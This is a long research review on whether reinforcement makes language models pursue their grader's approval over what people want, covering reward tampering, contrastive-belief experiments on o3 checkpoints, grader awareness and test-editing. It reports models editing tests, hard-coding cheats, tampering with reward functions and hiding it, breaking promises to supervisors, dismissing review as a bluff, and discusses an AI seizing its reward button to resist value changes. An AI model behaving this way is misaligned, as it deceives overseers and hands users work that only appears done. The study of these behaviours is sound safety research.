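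These experiments show that reward can tie a model's behaviour to a concept of its scorer, and that the model can then act in ways the scorer favours but training never rewarded. They give little evidence about how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the concept in advance and produced many of the training answers by telling the model to maximise its score. The biases were also so odd that they had little in common except that the scorer favoured them. In ordinary training, highly rated answers usually share a more obvious feature, their helpfulness to people, although this may change when an automated grader replaces the human rater.

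### Approval as a source of real care

Approval can compete with caring about the right things, but in people it may also be one of the ways that caring develops. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, argues that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward", which makes it feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. The reward is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other, and it generalises to situations where the other person is absent but easy to imagine.

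This explains why people follow norms when nobody is watching, and take pride in doing so. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving up for a car. Saving is unpleasant in some ways, but the person doesn't have to wait three months for a reward, because they feel proud of the plan straight away, perhaps while imagining what friends would think of it.

Byrnes doesn't expect ordinary rewards to have the same effect on a machine. He predicts that if someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules, the robot will develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and be ready to deceive. The button responds only to what the observer sees, whereas the human reward can respond to a person's own thoughts. Someone who imagines how a friend would regard a secret plan to cheat may therefore feel bad about it before doing anything. On this account, ratings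 of a chatbot's answers are more like the button, since a rater who sees only the answer can't reward the motive behind it.

Byrnes offers Approval Reward partly because shard theory's explanation of why people aren't ruthless doesn't satisfy him. The two ideas can work together, because an inborn reward for imagined approval would be one more circuit that strengthens whatever thinking is active when it fires. It could also help with Turner's problem, because the reward could come before John's compliment. If Turner imagines John admiring careful work while he is doing that work, the reward arrives while the careful thinking is active and can strengthen that thinking.

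Language models already show some of the behaviour that Byrnes associates with Approval Reward. He attributes this to their imitation of people and takes no position on whether it will last as they become more powerful. He expects systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack such a drive unless programmers put it in, and says that nobody yet knows how to do that.

Even a working copy might not be safe. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader who had been selfless to an unhealthy degree described replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose. Afterwards, they began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves. Another commenter worried that an AI might modify its own source of approval, or find ways to fool the people who supplied it. Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns of the same kind, but no proof that the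 idea couldn't work.

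## Reward and the grader as the proxy

When a model learns to write code or do mathematics, the grader is usually a program that runs tests or checks the answer. The model can't flatter such a grader, but every reward still comes with a passing verdict. The model could therefore learn to aim for that verdict, or for the reward itself, instead of for working code. A model is reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it wants the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

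In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward would probably not become a trained system's main value. He has since withdrawn one of his reasons. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much models' behaviour depends on what they think the grader wants.

### The argument from the order of learning

Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network represents rubbish and bins as it works, so each press strengthens routines for picking up rubbish and putting it away. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often, but nothing in its training has made it want that.

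A clever robot would also have a reason to leave the button alone. It now wants the rubbish put away, and if it trained itself to press buttons, it would stop doing that. Turner thinks people likewise mostly avoid stimulating their own reward circuitry because they care about things like their dogs and don't want to stop caring. The argument depends on the order of events, so he advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until it can predict what pressing it would do.

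One objection is that the robot might reason from the start that putting rubbish away will lead to reward, and training would then strengthen that reasoning. Turner replied by supposing that the robot works in a room with blue walls. Someone could equally ask why it wouldn't reason that putting rubbish away will lead to the wall being blue, and end up caring about blue walls. He saw no reason to single out either thought.

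The blue-wall reply is fair for a robot that knows nothing about its training, but it is weaker for a language model. Predicting the grader's verdict helps the robot choose between actions, while predicting the wall's colour doesn't, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does. A language model's training data also includes a lot of text about machines that learn from rewards, and a programming task that comes with tests gives the model an obvious reason to think about grading.

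Turner also answered the more general argument that training selects for high reward and so will produce systems that want reward. He pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. This refutes the claim that training must produce a system that wants reward, but a system could still come to want it.

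He still allowed for some reward-seeking. He thought most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He expected capable machines to have similar but secondary values around reward.

Turner also conceded that if training covers many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills only in its own setting, while thinking about reward could be strengthened by all of them. He added that training selects equally hard for simply doing the rewarded activities. In his diamond story, the diamond concept had "job security" because every task ended with a diamond, so every task could reinforce it. The concession looks more important now because a language model's reinforcement has no equivalent of the diamond. Its tasks may have little in common except that someone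 wants them done and something scores the result, so the concept of the grader could be the one that every task reinforces.

### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

By late 2025 Turner no longer endorsed the argument from the order of learning. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement, when the system wouldn't yet know about reward. He still thinks the argument holds for people. But language models already know what reward is when reinforcement begins, so by shard theory's own logic, reinforcement can strengthen any thoughts they have about reward into shards that seek it. Turner explained that in 2022 he was more used to thinking about robots.

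He gave two other reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely than he once did. Pretraining text contains the stereotype of a smart AI that always seeks reward, and a model that classifies itself as a smart AI might imitate it. He had also come to think that language models are easier to steer than he expected, toward bad aims as well as good ones, so someone could probably get a model to prioritize reward just by telling it to.

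Turner kept three claims from the 2022 essay. The first two are that reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues, and that in realistic settings a reward function does not represent a goal. Both are about what reward does during training, so finding a model that pursues reward would not refute them. The third is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement won't mainly pursue the reward signal. He still expects that no system will become a reward optimizer through ordinary reinforcement.

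Many readers thought language models had already refuted this prediction by cheating on programming tests. Turner attributes this conclusion to the term "reward hacking", which a 2016 paper used for two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the outputs needed to pass the tests. In reward optimization, it tries to maximize the reward itself. It might overwrite the reward function to always return the highest possible value, or search for a strange input that gets the highest score from its particular reward model. Turner thinks researchers have so far observed almost nothing but specification gaming.

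The boundary isn't always clear. One reader told Turner about an AI that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another reader replied that this would count as specification gaming, because the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, but agreed that there are probably edge cases.

### The test for a reward optimizer

Turner published the conditions that would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show a system that, given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from standard reinforcement, not from instructions or examples that taught the system to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever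 assigns the reward.

If a system ever met these conditions, Turner would also ask whether reinforcement alone was responsible or the system had learned the idea from stories about AI. Researchers could test this by repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI, or by showing that the behaviour persists when they remove the AI stereotype.

Turner cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that his prediction has held so far. He says Claude modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, but Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports that the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768. In seven of those 45 trials it also covered up the tampering, and Turner may have confused the two counts. Tampering was still rare, at about one trial in 730 instead of one in 4,100.

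The comparison model is a bigger problem for him. Anthropic gave a model trained only to be helpful the same opportunity to tamper, and it never did in 100,000 trials. The model that did tamper had first been trained on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with echoing a user's political views and later including altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. None of those tasks rewarded changing the reward function. Training away the flattery made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it, so the early tasks apparently strengthened something broader than the particular tricks they rewarded.

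The experiment's result is far below Turner's 70%, and Anthropic had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private place to plan. Still, the experiment shows that specification gaming can occasionally lead to tampering, so the two behaviours are less independent than Turner's distinction might suggest.

Tampering is also only one kind of reward optimization. A system could do its assigned work well but only for the reward, and nobody could tell from its behavior. Turner thinks a model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of its motive either. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward for its own sake or for some other purpose.

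### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

The researchers trained models on invented documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, that describe a world where the grader has a certain preference. They did this instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would really reward that. Each preference had about 4,600 documents. They describe what the grader rewards but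 never how an AI responds, because a model might simply copy the behaviour.

Even when the model accepts a belief about the grader, its response may not reveal its motive. Suppose it learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may want to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. A model in early trials made this kind of inference. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that EU law preferred comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and began to use comprehensions.

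The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measurement is:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate of comprehensions when the users want them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the users, a negative gap means the reverse, and a gap of zero means it uses comprehensions equally often in both cases. The researchers repeated the procedure with two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

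To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which authority each version was trained to please. The grader version favoured the grader over the users by 81 percentage points. The method was less successful with the user version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three other sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader.

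They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken at successive stages of a reinforcement run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority that the documents described. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets.

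### A promise that depends on the grader

A choice of quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In their test, a model must promise its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it cannot finish its programming task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

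The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

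The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it more dishonest, but the opposite belief made it mostly honest. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because documents about honesty bring the subject to mind. The comparison between beliefs matters most here because both copies read about honesty, but only the late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on who wanted honesty.

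In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any lie or broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise, and used the forbidden tool anyway. Here it knew what its developers wanted, as the documents described it, but acted on what it believed the grader would reward.

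Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to program by rewarding them for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers compared each model with its original version on the choice between comprehensions and loops, and averaged the gap over the three rival authorities.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap before or early in training | Gap after or late in training |
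|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | Breaking a promise to finish the task | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained by Redwood | Using comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained by Redwood | Using comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating. If a model had learned only to edit tests, its coding style should not have changed. The larger gaps therefore suggest that training strengthened a general tendency to follow the grader. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, possibly because documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership have little relevance to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood also noticed that this model learned reward-seeking more slowly.

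*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined three families of smaller models, which ended up cheating at rates of 45–50% in a coding environment. It looked for signs that a model could judge whether its solution did the intended task, predict what the flawed evaluator would accept, and find a way to exploit the difference. Visible cheating appeared only once direct probes of the model also detected these signs. This fits the idea that reinforcement works through the model's concept of its evaluator, although practice at cheating might also have sharpened that concept.

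Contrast trials are little help against a concept like "the grader will reward this". If a model correctly predicts what its grader will reward, no trial can penalise it for acting on that prediction, because the grader decides the reward.

Højmark and colleagues caution that the rise over training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They add that training on documents might also change a model in unintended ways, and that models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

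### What safety training changed in o3

The missing safety training matters because OpenAI's released o3 had received it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares the released model with early and late checkpoints from the same kind of run. The prompt contains an instruction and a hint that breaking it by giving an odd number would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

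The late checkpoint followed hints about a "reward", and increasingly about a "score" or "grade", but not hints about a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever the hint suggested. It also worked out a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In one such case it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

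The released model's lower rate suggests that safety training either weakened the tendency or taught the model when to hide it. Participants in the discussion disagreed about which. One thought OpenAI had probably not trained o3 on tasks like this one, so a model that had only become better at cheating would probably still cheat here. Another replied that o3 still cheats in ordinary use and behaves better partly because it recognises alignment tests. If so, some of the improvement comes from the model's beliefs about what a grader will reward.

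### A payoff the model can see

The o3 experiments compare models after different amounts of training, and many things change during a long run. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) tested the role of an active concept more directly. They trained policies in an artificial environment called MoneyWorld and varied whether they showed the policies their payoff during the task.

Policies trained with the display pursued the reward in new kinds of task, to the detriment of the work they were supposed to do. When the researchers changed the display to reward something else, the policies pursued that instead. Policies trained without the display stayed honest.

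The two-concept policy from earlier shows why the update rule would produce this difference. Suppose one concept is "this does the task" and the other is "the display shows a reward for this", and both have an activity of 1.0. After two rewarded actions, both weights are about 0.77. If the display is hidden during training, the display concept has an activity of zero, so its weight stays at zero and the task concept's weight reaches about 0.88.

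Both policies then get the chance to do something that fails the task (−1.0) but that the display pays for (1.0).

| Training | Chance of the wrong action with the display showing | Chance of the wrong action with the display hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Display visible | 50% | 32% |
| Display hidden | 29% | 29% |

The reward was the same in both versions of this example. The display affects only the policy that represented it when acting, and covering the display removes that effect. Che and Wu found a similar reversal. They trained a model only on harmless tasks about money, then gave it a choice between a safe and an unsafe action. Normally, it always chose the safe action. It switched to the unsafe action when a dashboard showed a payoff for it, and switched back when the researchers hid the dashboard. The effect appeared in models of different sizes and families.

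This is good evidence that what a system represents while it acts helps determine what it comes to pursue. The display's visibility is only part of the explanation, though, since Che and Wu conclude that a model learns greed when following the display increases its reward. Following a display unrelated to the reward should add little reward on average, just as compliments add little if they don't affect a chatbot's ratings.

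The results also fit shard theory's claim that values are active only in certain contexts. The model kept its safe behaviour, and anyone who tested it without a dashboard would have found nothing wrong. But it didn't need to understand reinforcement to behave this way. It may have cared about the displayed number much as the maze agent cared about the colour yellow. The o3 checkpoints, by contrast, had to recall what they had learned about a grader they couldn't see.

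### Thoughts about the grader that a model doesn't write down

A model can represent its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released that June, describes a search for unstated thoughts about the grader. The researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, and checked its results with simpler detectors.

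Researchers found that one model was often aware of a grader in certain coding tasks, especially those where the grader was easy to exploit, and that this awareness increased during training. Usually the model seemed only to expect its work to be graded, but in some cases the evidence suggested that it was deliberately trying to satisfy the grader.

The researchers then suppressed the internal representation of the grader while the model worked. The model's reward fell, so the representation had been influencing its behaviour. The changes were mostly superficial, though. The model lost some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage but that Anthropic didn't consider obviously desirable. It did not become strikingly more misaligned. In shard theory's terms, the grader concept had become bound to some of the model's behaviour, but the behaviour that matters most for safety did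 not seem to depend on it.

The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks. When Anthropic made the training tasks look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed considerably, though awareness of the grader fell modestly at most. So something else about those tasks must also have been influencing the habits.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward. Similarly, a student may know that an essay will be marked and still write it out of interest in the subject. The paper also cites an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Suppressing the concept of the grader,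 as Anthropic did, comes closer to testing the motive, because it shows what the model does when that concept has less influence.

Anthropic's result is more reassuring than the one from o3, but the two are hard to compare. Unlike the o3 checkpoints, Claude had been through training meant to give it good values. Anthropic also suppressed the concept, whereas Højmark and colleagues left it in place and changed what the model believed the grader wanted. A model might behave well with the concept suppressed and still behave badly if it believed that its grader rewarded lying.

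### Whether reward is the end or a means

None of these experiments shows why a model tries to satisfy its grader. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may have another goal and expect that scoring well will protect that goal from further training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since a model under supervision acts the same way in either case. The two would act differently once graders could no longer affect the model, because a model that had sought approval only as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it.

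Even an attempt to seize the reward button could be ambiguous. In a note to Turner's 2022 essay, Pope wrote that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He counted that as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Some people who saw the late checkpoint's reasoning in the odd-number experiment concluded that it cared only about reward in the task at hand, but one of the researchers thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". A commenter disagreed, arguing that a schemer with long-term plans would not expose itself by taking such obvious bait. The researcher replied that the late checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that getting caught would have bad consequences for it. It might also reason, perhaps correctly, that nobody would pay for expensive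 retraining because of a toy problem. And a habit of seeking reward could begin as a means to some other goal and later operate without the model thinking of that goal.

These results don't meet Turner's stricter test either. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise both finished the task and earned the reward the checkpoint expected, so it never had to choose between them. The coding-style test didn't force that choice either, because a program works with either kind of quotation mark. The odd-number experiment comes closer, since the model disobeys its instructions to get a reward, but it is one artificial task and the model doesn't interfere with the reward signal. Redwood's models edited the tests that decided their rewards, which is close to tampering. But they had learned to do this to get solutions accepted, and Højmark and colleagues didn't offer them a reward separate from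 any task.

Turner's prediction therefore stands, but it doesn't cover everything a designer would want to know. A reward optimizer in his sense doesn't need a concept of reward, as long as it reliably makes the right choices. A reward-seeker in Højmark's sense must represent its grader, but it might never prefer reward to finishing its work. The late o3 checkpoint seems to be a reward-seeker of this kind, at least on the tasks the researchers tried, and whether it kept its word depended largely on what it believed about the grader.

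## Models that know what is wanted and do something else

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that recent models, chiefly OpenAI's o3, had gamed ordinary coding tasks in its tests. When METR asked the models about it, they said this was not what the user wanted. Unlike the o3 checkpoint that broke its promise, these models had not read invented documents about graders.

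A correct answer to a later question doesn't show what the model represented while it was writing the code, or why it cheated. To show that a network knows what is wanted but is motivated by something else, researchers need to find the intended concept in the network, either by reading its activations or by getting the model to state the concept. They also need cases where the proxy and the intended concept would lead to different actions and the model acts on the proxy. They then need to change each concept inside the network and see which change affects the model's choice. Without that last step, they know only that a network that misbehaves also contains the intended concept.

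### Finding a goal and moving it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations. Ablation removes some of the activity, and steering adds activity along a chosen direction, often the difference between the network's average activations in two kinds of situation. If the behaviour changes, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the activity probably plays a part in the behaviour.

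Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with one of the cheese-seeking maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork where the two routes parted, were right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even when the walk was no shorter. In shard theory's terms, the agent would have two shards, one of which becomes active when cheese is in view nearby.

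About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked where the cheese was. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the agent to an empty spot of their choosing by raising a single activation out of 32,768.

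The agent sometimes ignored the marked spot, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. So a network can represent a goal and have that representation connected to its movements, but still go somewhere else.

Mini and colleagues also computed the difference that cheese makes to the network's activations. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. After the subtraction, the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. This is a general difficulty with such experiments, because an agent that no longer wants something may behave the same way as one that can no longer see it.

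The maze agent did not represent its designers' wish for it to reach the cheese, but language models can represent what a person wants, how a test will score the result, and the difference between the two.

### What a coding model learns before it cheats

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracks how these abilities grow during reinforcement learning. In its main experiments, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters trained on competitive programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests, which the model could pass by cheating. For example, it could return an object that compares equal to anything in Python, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The researchers used a complete set of tests, kept out of the reward, to tell real solutions from cheats.

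Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same collection of solutions. They asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether it could pass those tests and still fail the task. The model saw no test results. Two other language models scored its answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers also trained probes on the model's activations from just before it answered.

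| What the model could do | Training step when it appeared in answers | Training step when it appeared in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Give a clear verdict on whether a solution does the task | 27 | 22 |
| Predict whether the tests will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explain how a wrong solution could pass | 103 | 96 |

The model began sustained cheating at about step 164, defined as cheating on at least a quarter of problems at two checks in a row. By the end of training, it cheated on about 65% of problems.

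The score in the first row measures how clear and well justified the model's verdict is, not whether it is right. At step 40, the model defended 82% of the cheating solutions it considered as correct and labelled 11% as wrong. It labelled 52% as wrong by step 140 and 74% by step 200. So the model learned to give clear verdicts before it learned to give accurate ones. Still, it identified about half of the cheats as failures shortly before it began to cheat regularly.

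The three scores together also predicted later cheating. Some checkpoints cheated on fewer than 5% of problems but already did well on all three questions. Twenty steps later, they cheated on 37%. Checkpoints that did badly on the questions started out cheating on 15–30% of problems, but cheated on only 25% after the same number of steps. The scores predict cheating partly because a model has to know how to exploit a test before it can do so reliably, so the forecast doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve.

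The researchers learned more about motive by changing the reward. At about step 180 they copied the model and began rewarding the copy according to the complete tests. Within 20 steps its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6%, and it later reached 3%. Its ability to recognise and explain cheats hardly changed. After 80 steps they switched the copy back to the flawed tests, and within another 22 steps it was cheating on a quarter of problems. The original had taken 164 steps to reach that rate. Training had changed what the model did with its knowledge without removing it, as in the models that Pandey trained against sycophancy.

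For other copies, the researchers kept the flawed tests but blocked two of the three known ways to cheat. Those copies switched to the remaining method, which accounted for 85–91% of their cheating. They became better at explaining that method 12–17 steps before they began using it more. A model that had only memorised a few tricks would not be expected to adapt in this order.

Ablating the activation directions for all three abilities at once reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, more than ablating random directions did. The model's accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator in view barely changed, from 61% to 59%. But with an evaluator in view, the model also failed more problems without cheating, and it produced fewer of the partly correct solutions that had passed the tests honestly. The directions therefore affect how the model deals with an evaluator, whether or not it cheats.

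This doesn't identify the motive either. Removing a burglar's knowledge of locks would reduce burglaries but wouldn't show why the burglar steals. The researchers also removed the three directions together, so the result can't show whether the model's idea of a correct solution influenced its choice.

The proxy may not be the test's verdict either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracked three concepts in models that were learning to cheat and found that a direction for "shortcut" rose along with cheating much more consistently than directions for deception or for awareness of being evaluated. Reward may therefore have strengthened something closer to "here is an easy way to finish" than to "this will fool the grader".

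### Mistakes that look like motives

Researchers have to establish that a model understood the situation before they conclude that it ignored what someone wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show that a model's behaviour can be misleading. They gave language models small puzzles on text maps, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers really wanted. The prompts showed the map and the possible moves but did not state the goal.

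One map contains a tile that may shut the agent down. The agent should neither avoid the tile nor disable it to earn more reward. A large Qwen reasoning model got close to the best possible hidden score, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, after the shutdown, wrote that the item "must have been picked up". Its high score is therefore not evidence that it was willing to let people switch it off.

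A model that misunderstands its goal can also look reckless. The researchers trained smaller models to cross an island, and many of them learned to walk into the water. They had apparently mistaken the water for the goal, since reaching either one ends the run. The reward encouraged this mistake because the models lost a point for each step, so they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by searching for a long time and failing.

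In another puzzle, a boat should complete laps of a track but can earn reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow. When Çağatan and Zhao told one Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. A second Qwen model scored 48 without that instruction. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, since a capable model can work out the task from the map. But the instruction made up slightly more than half of the difference between the two models' scores, so not knowing the goal seems to explain much of the first model's failure.

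One remedy is to judge an agent's actions by its own beliefs about the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries this by decoding an agent's beliefs and plans from its activations as it navigates, then comparing its actions with both those beliefs and the true map. By that standard, the model that walked into the shutdown tile was competently pursuing an item that did not exist.

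### Whether coding models understood what they were doing

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation when the model writes down the problem before cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small Python tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

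GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 65–86% of their attempts, by editing the tests or writing a special case for the contradictory test. When they cheated, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time. Nobody had asked them about the conflict, so a later question can't have suggested it to them. Two Claude models never cheated on the same tasks.

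Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. With that sentence added, seven models made 280 attempts and never cheated. One interpretation is that the models had noticed the conflict but didn't know which side the user would take, since the original prompt also made acceptance depend on the tests. Another is that they did know, and the new sentence gave the user's wishes more influence. The lack of disclosure slightly favours the second interpretation, because a model that was unsure could have mentioned the conflict in its report. But a model can notice that a test is wrong without knowing what the user wants done about it.

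An explicit ban on cheating leaves less room for misunderstanding. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play text games such as Wordle with access to files they could use to cheat, including one containing the answer. Banning hacks reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it. Most of the models also cheated more as the games became harder. The rules were just as clear in the harder games, so something other than misunderstanding must have contributed.

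### Knowledge that the question may have produced

A model might also realize that a solution is wrong only when someone asks. The coding study's question about cheats practically prompts the model to look for one, because it is about how a solution could pass the tests and still fail the task. The answers showed more knowledge of such mechanisms than the reasoning the model wrote during training, which lacked about a third of what the questions brought out. The model may have known these things while it worked without writing them down, or it may have worked them out in response to the question.

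The activation probes in that study don't settle this, because the researchers read the activations after the model had processed the same question. They had good reason to, since showing the model a fixed solution kept the probe from simply detecting whichever cheat the model was writing at the time. But the early appearance of these abilities in the activations is therefore also evidence about a model that has been asked the question.

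The same uncertainty affects comparisons of models' written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement training for reasoning. Specification gaming increased by 32% to 170%. The trained models more often mentioned facts that make gaming possible, for example that they could still score highly on a task whose description was missing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models thought about these facts more often or only wrote them down more often.

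In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. It opened the script that would grade its work, saw that the script checked only the format, and invented a summary for the missing article. The model had seen that the file was empty and the check was weak before it acted, so the evidence that it knew these things doesn't depend on questioning it afterwards.

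### Represented but unused

Some researchers look for knowledge that is present inside a network but missing from its answers, whatever the cause. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could spot medical emergencies in 400 patient messages. A Qwen model caught 65 of the 144 dangerous cases, or 45%. A probe on its activations ranked a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

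The researchers then tried to use this knowledge to correct the model. Their best attempt at steering the Qwen model fixed 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed, but made it miss 4 it had caught. Clamping features associated with danger changed nothing. In a second model, designed around concepts that people can adjust, changing the concepts related to danger did no better than changing random ones.

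The probe's score probably overstates what the model knew. Doctors invented half of the messages, including 132 of the 144 dangerous cases. The other half were real and mostly harmless. A probe that could only tell invented messages from real ones would score about 0.83. The comparison with 45% is also uneven, because the probe only has to rank cases, whereas the model has to decide when a case is serious enough to report.

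Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much that last difference can matter. They asked a small Qwen model whether conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, though only half the conclusions did follow. A probe told valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. Much of this knowledge wasn't hidden, because the model's preference for "yes" over "no" was also stronger for valid conclusions, and ranked them with a score of 0.89. The model preferred "yes" in every case, but moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

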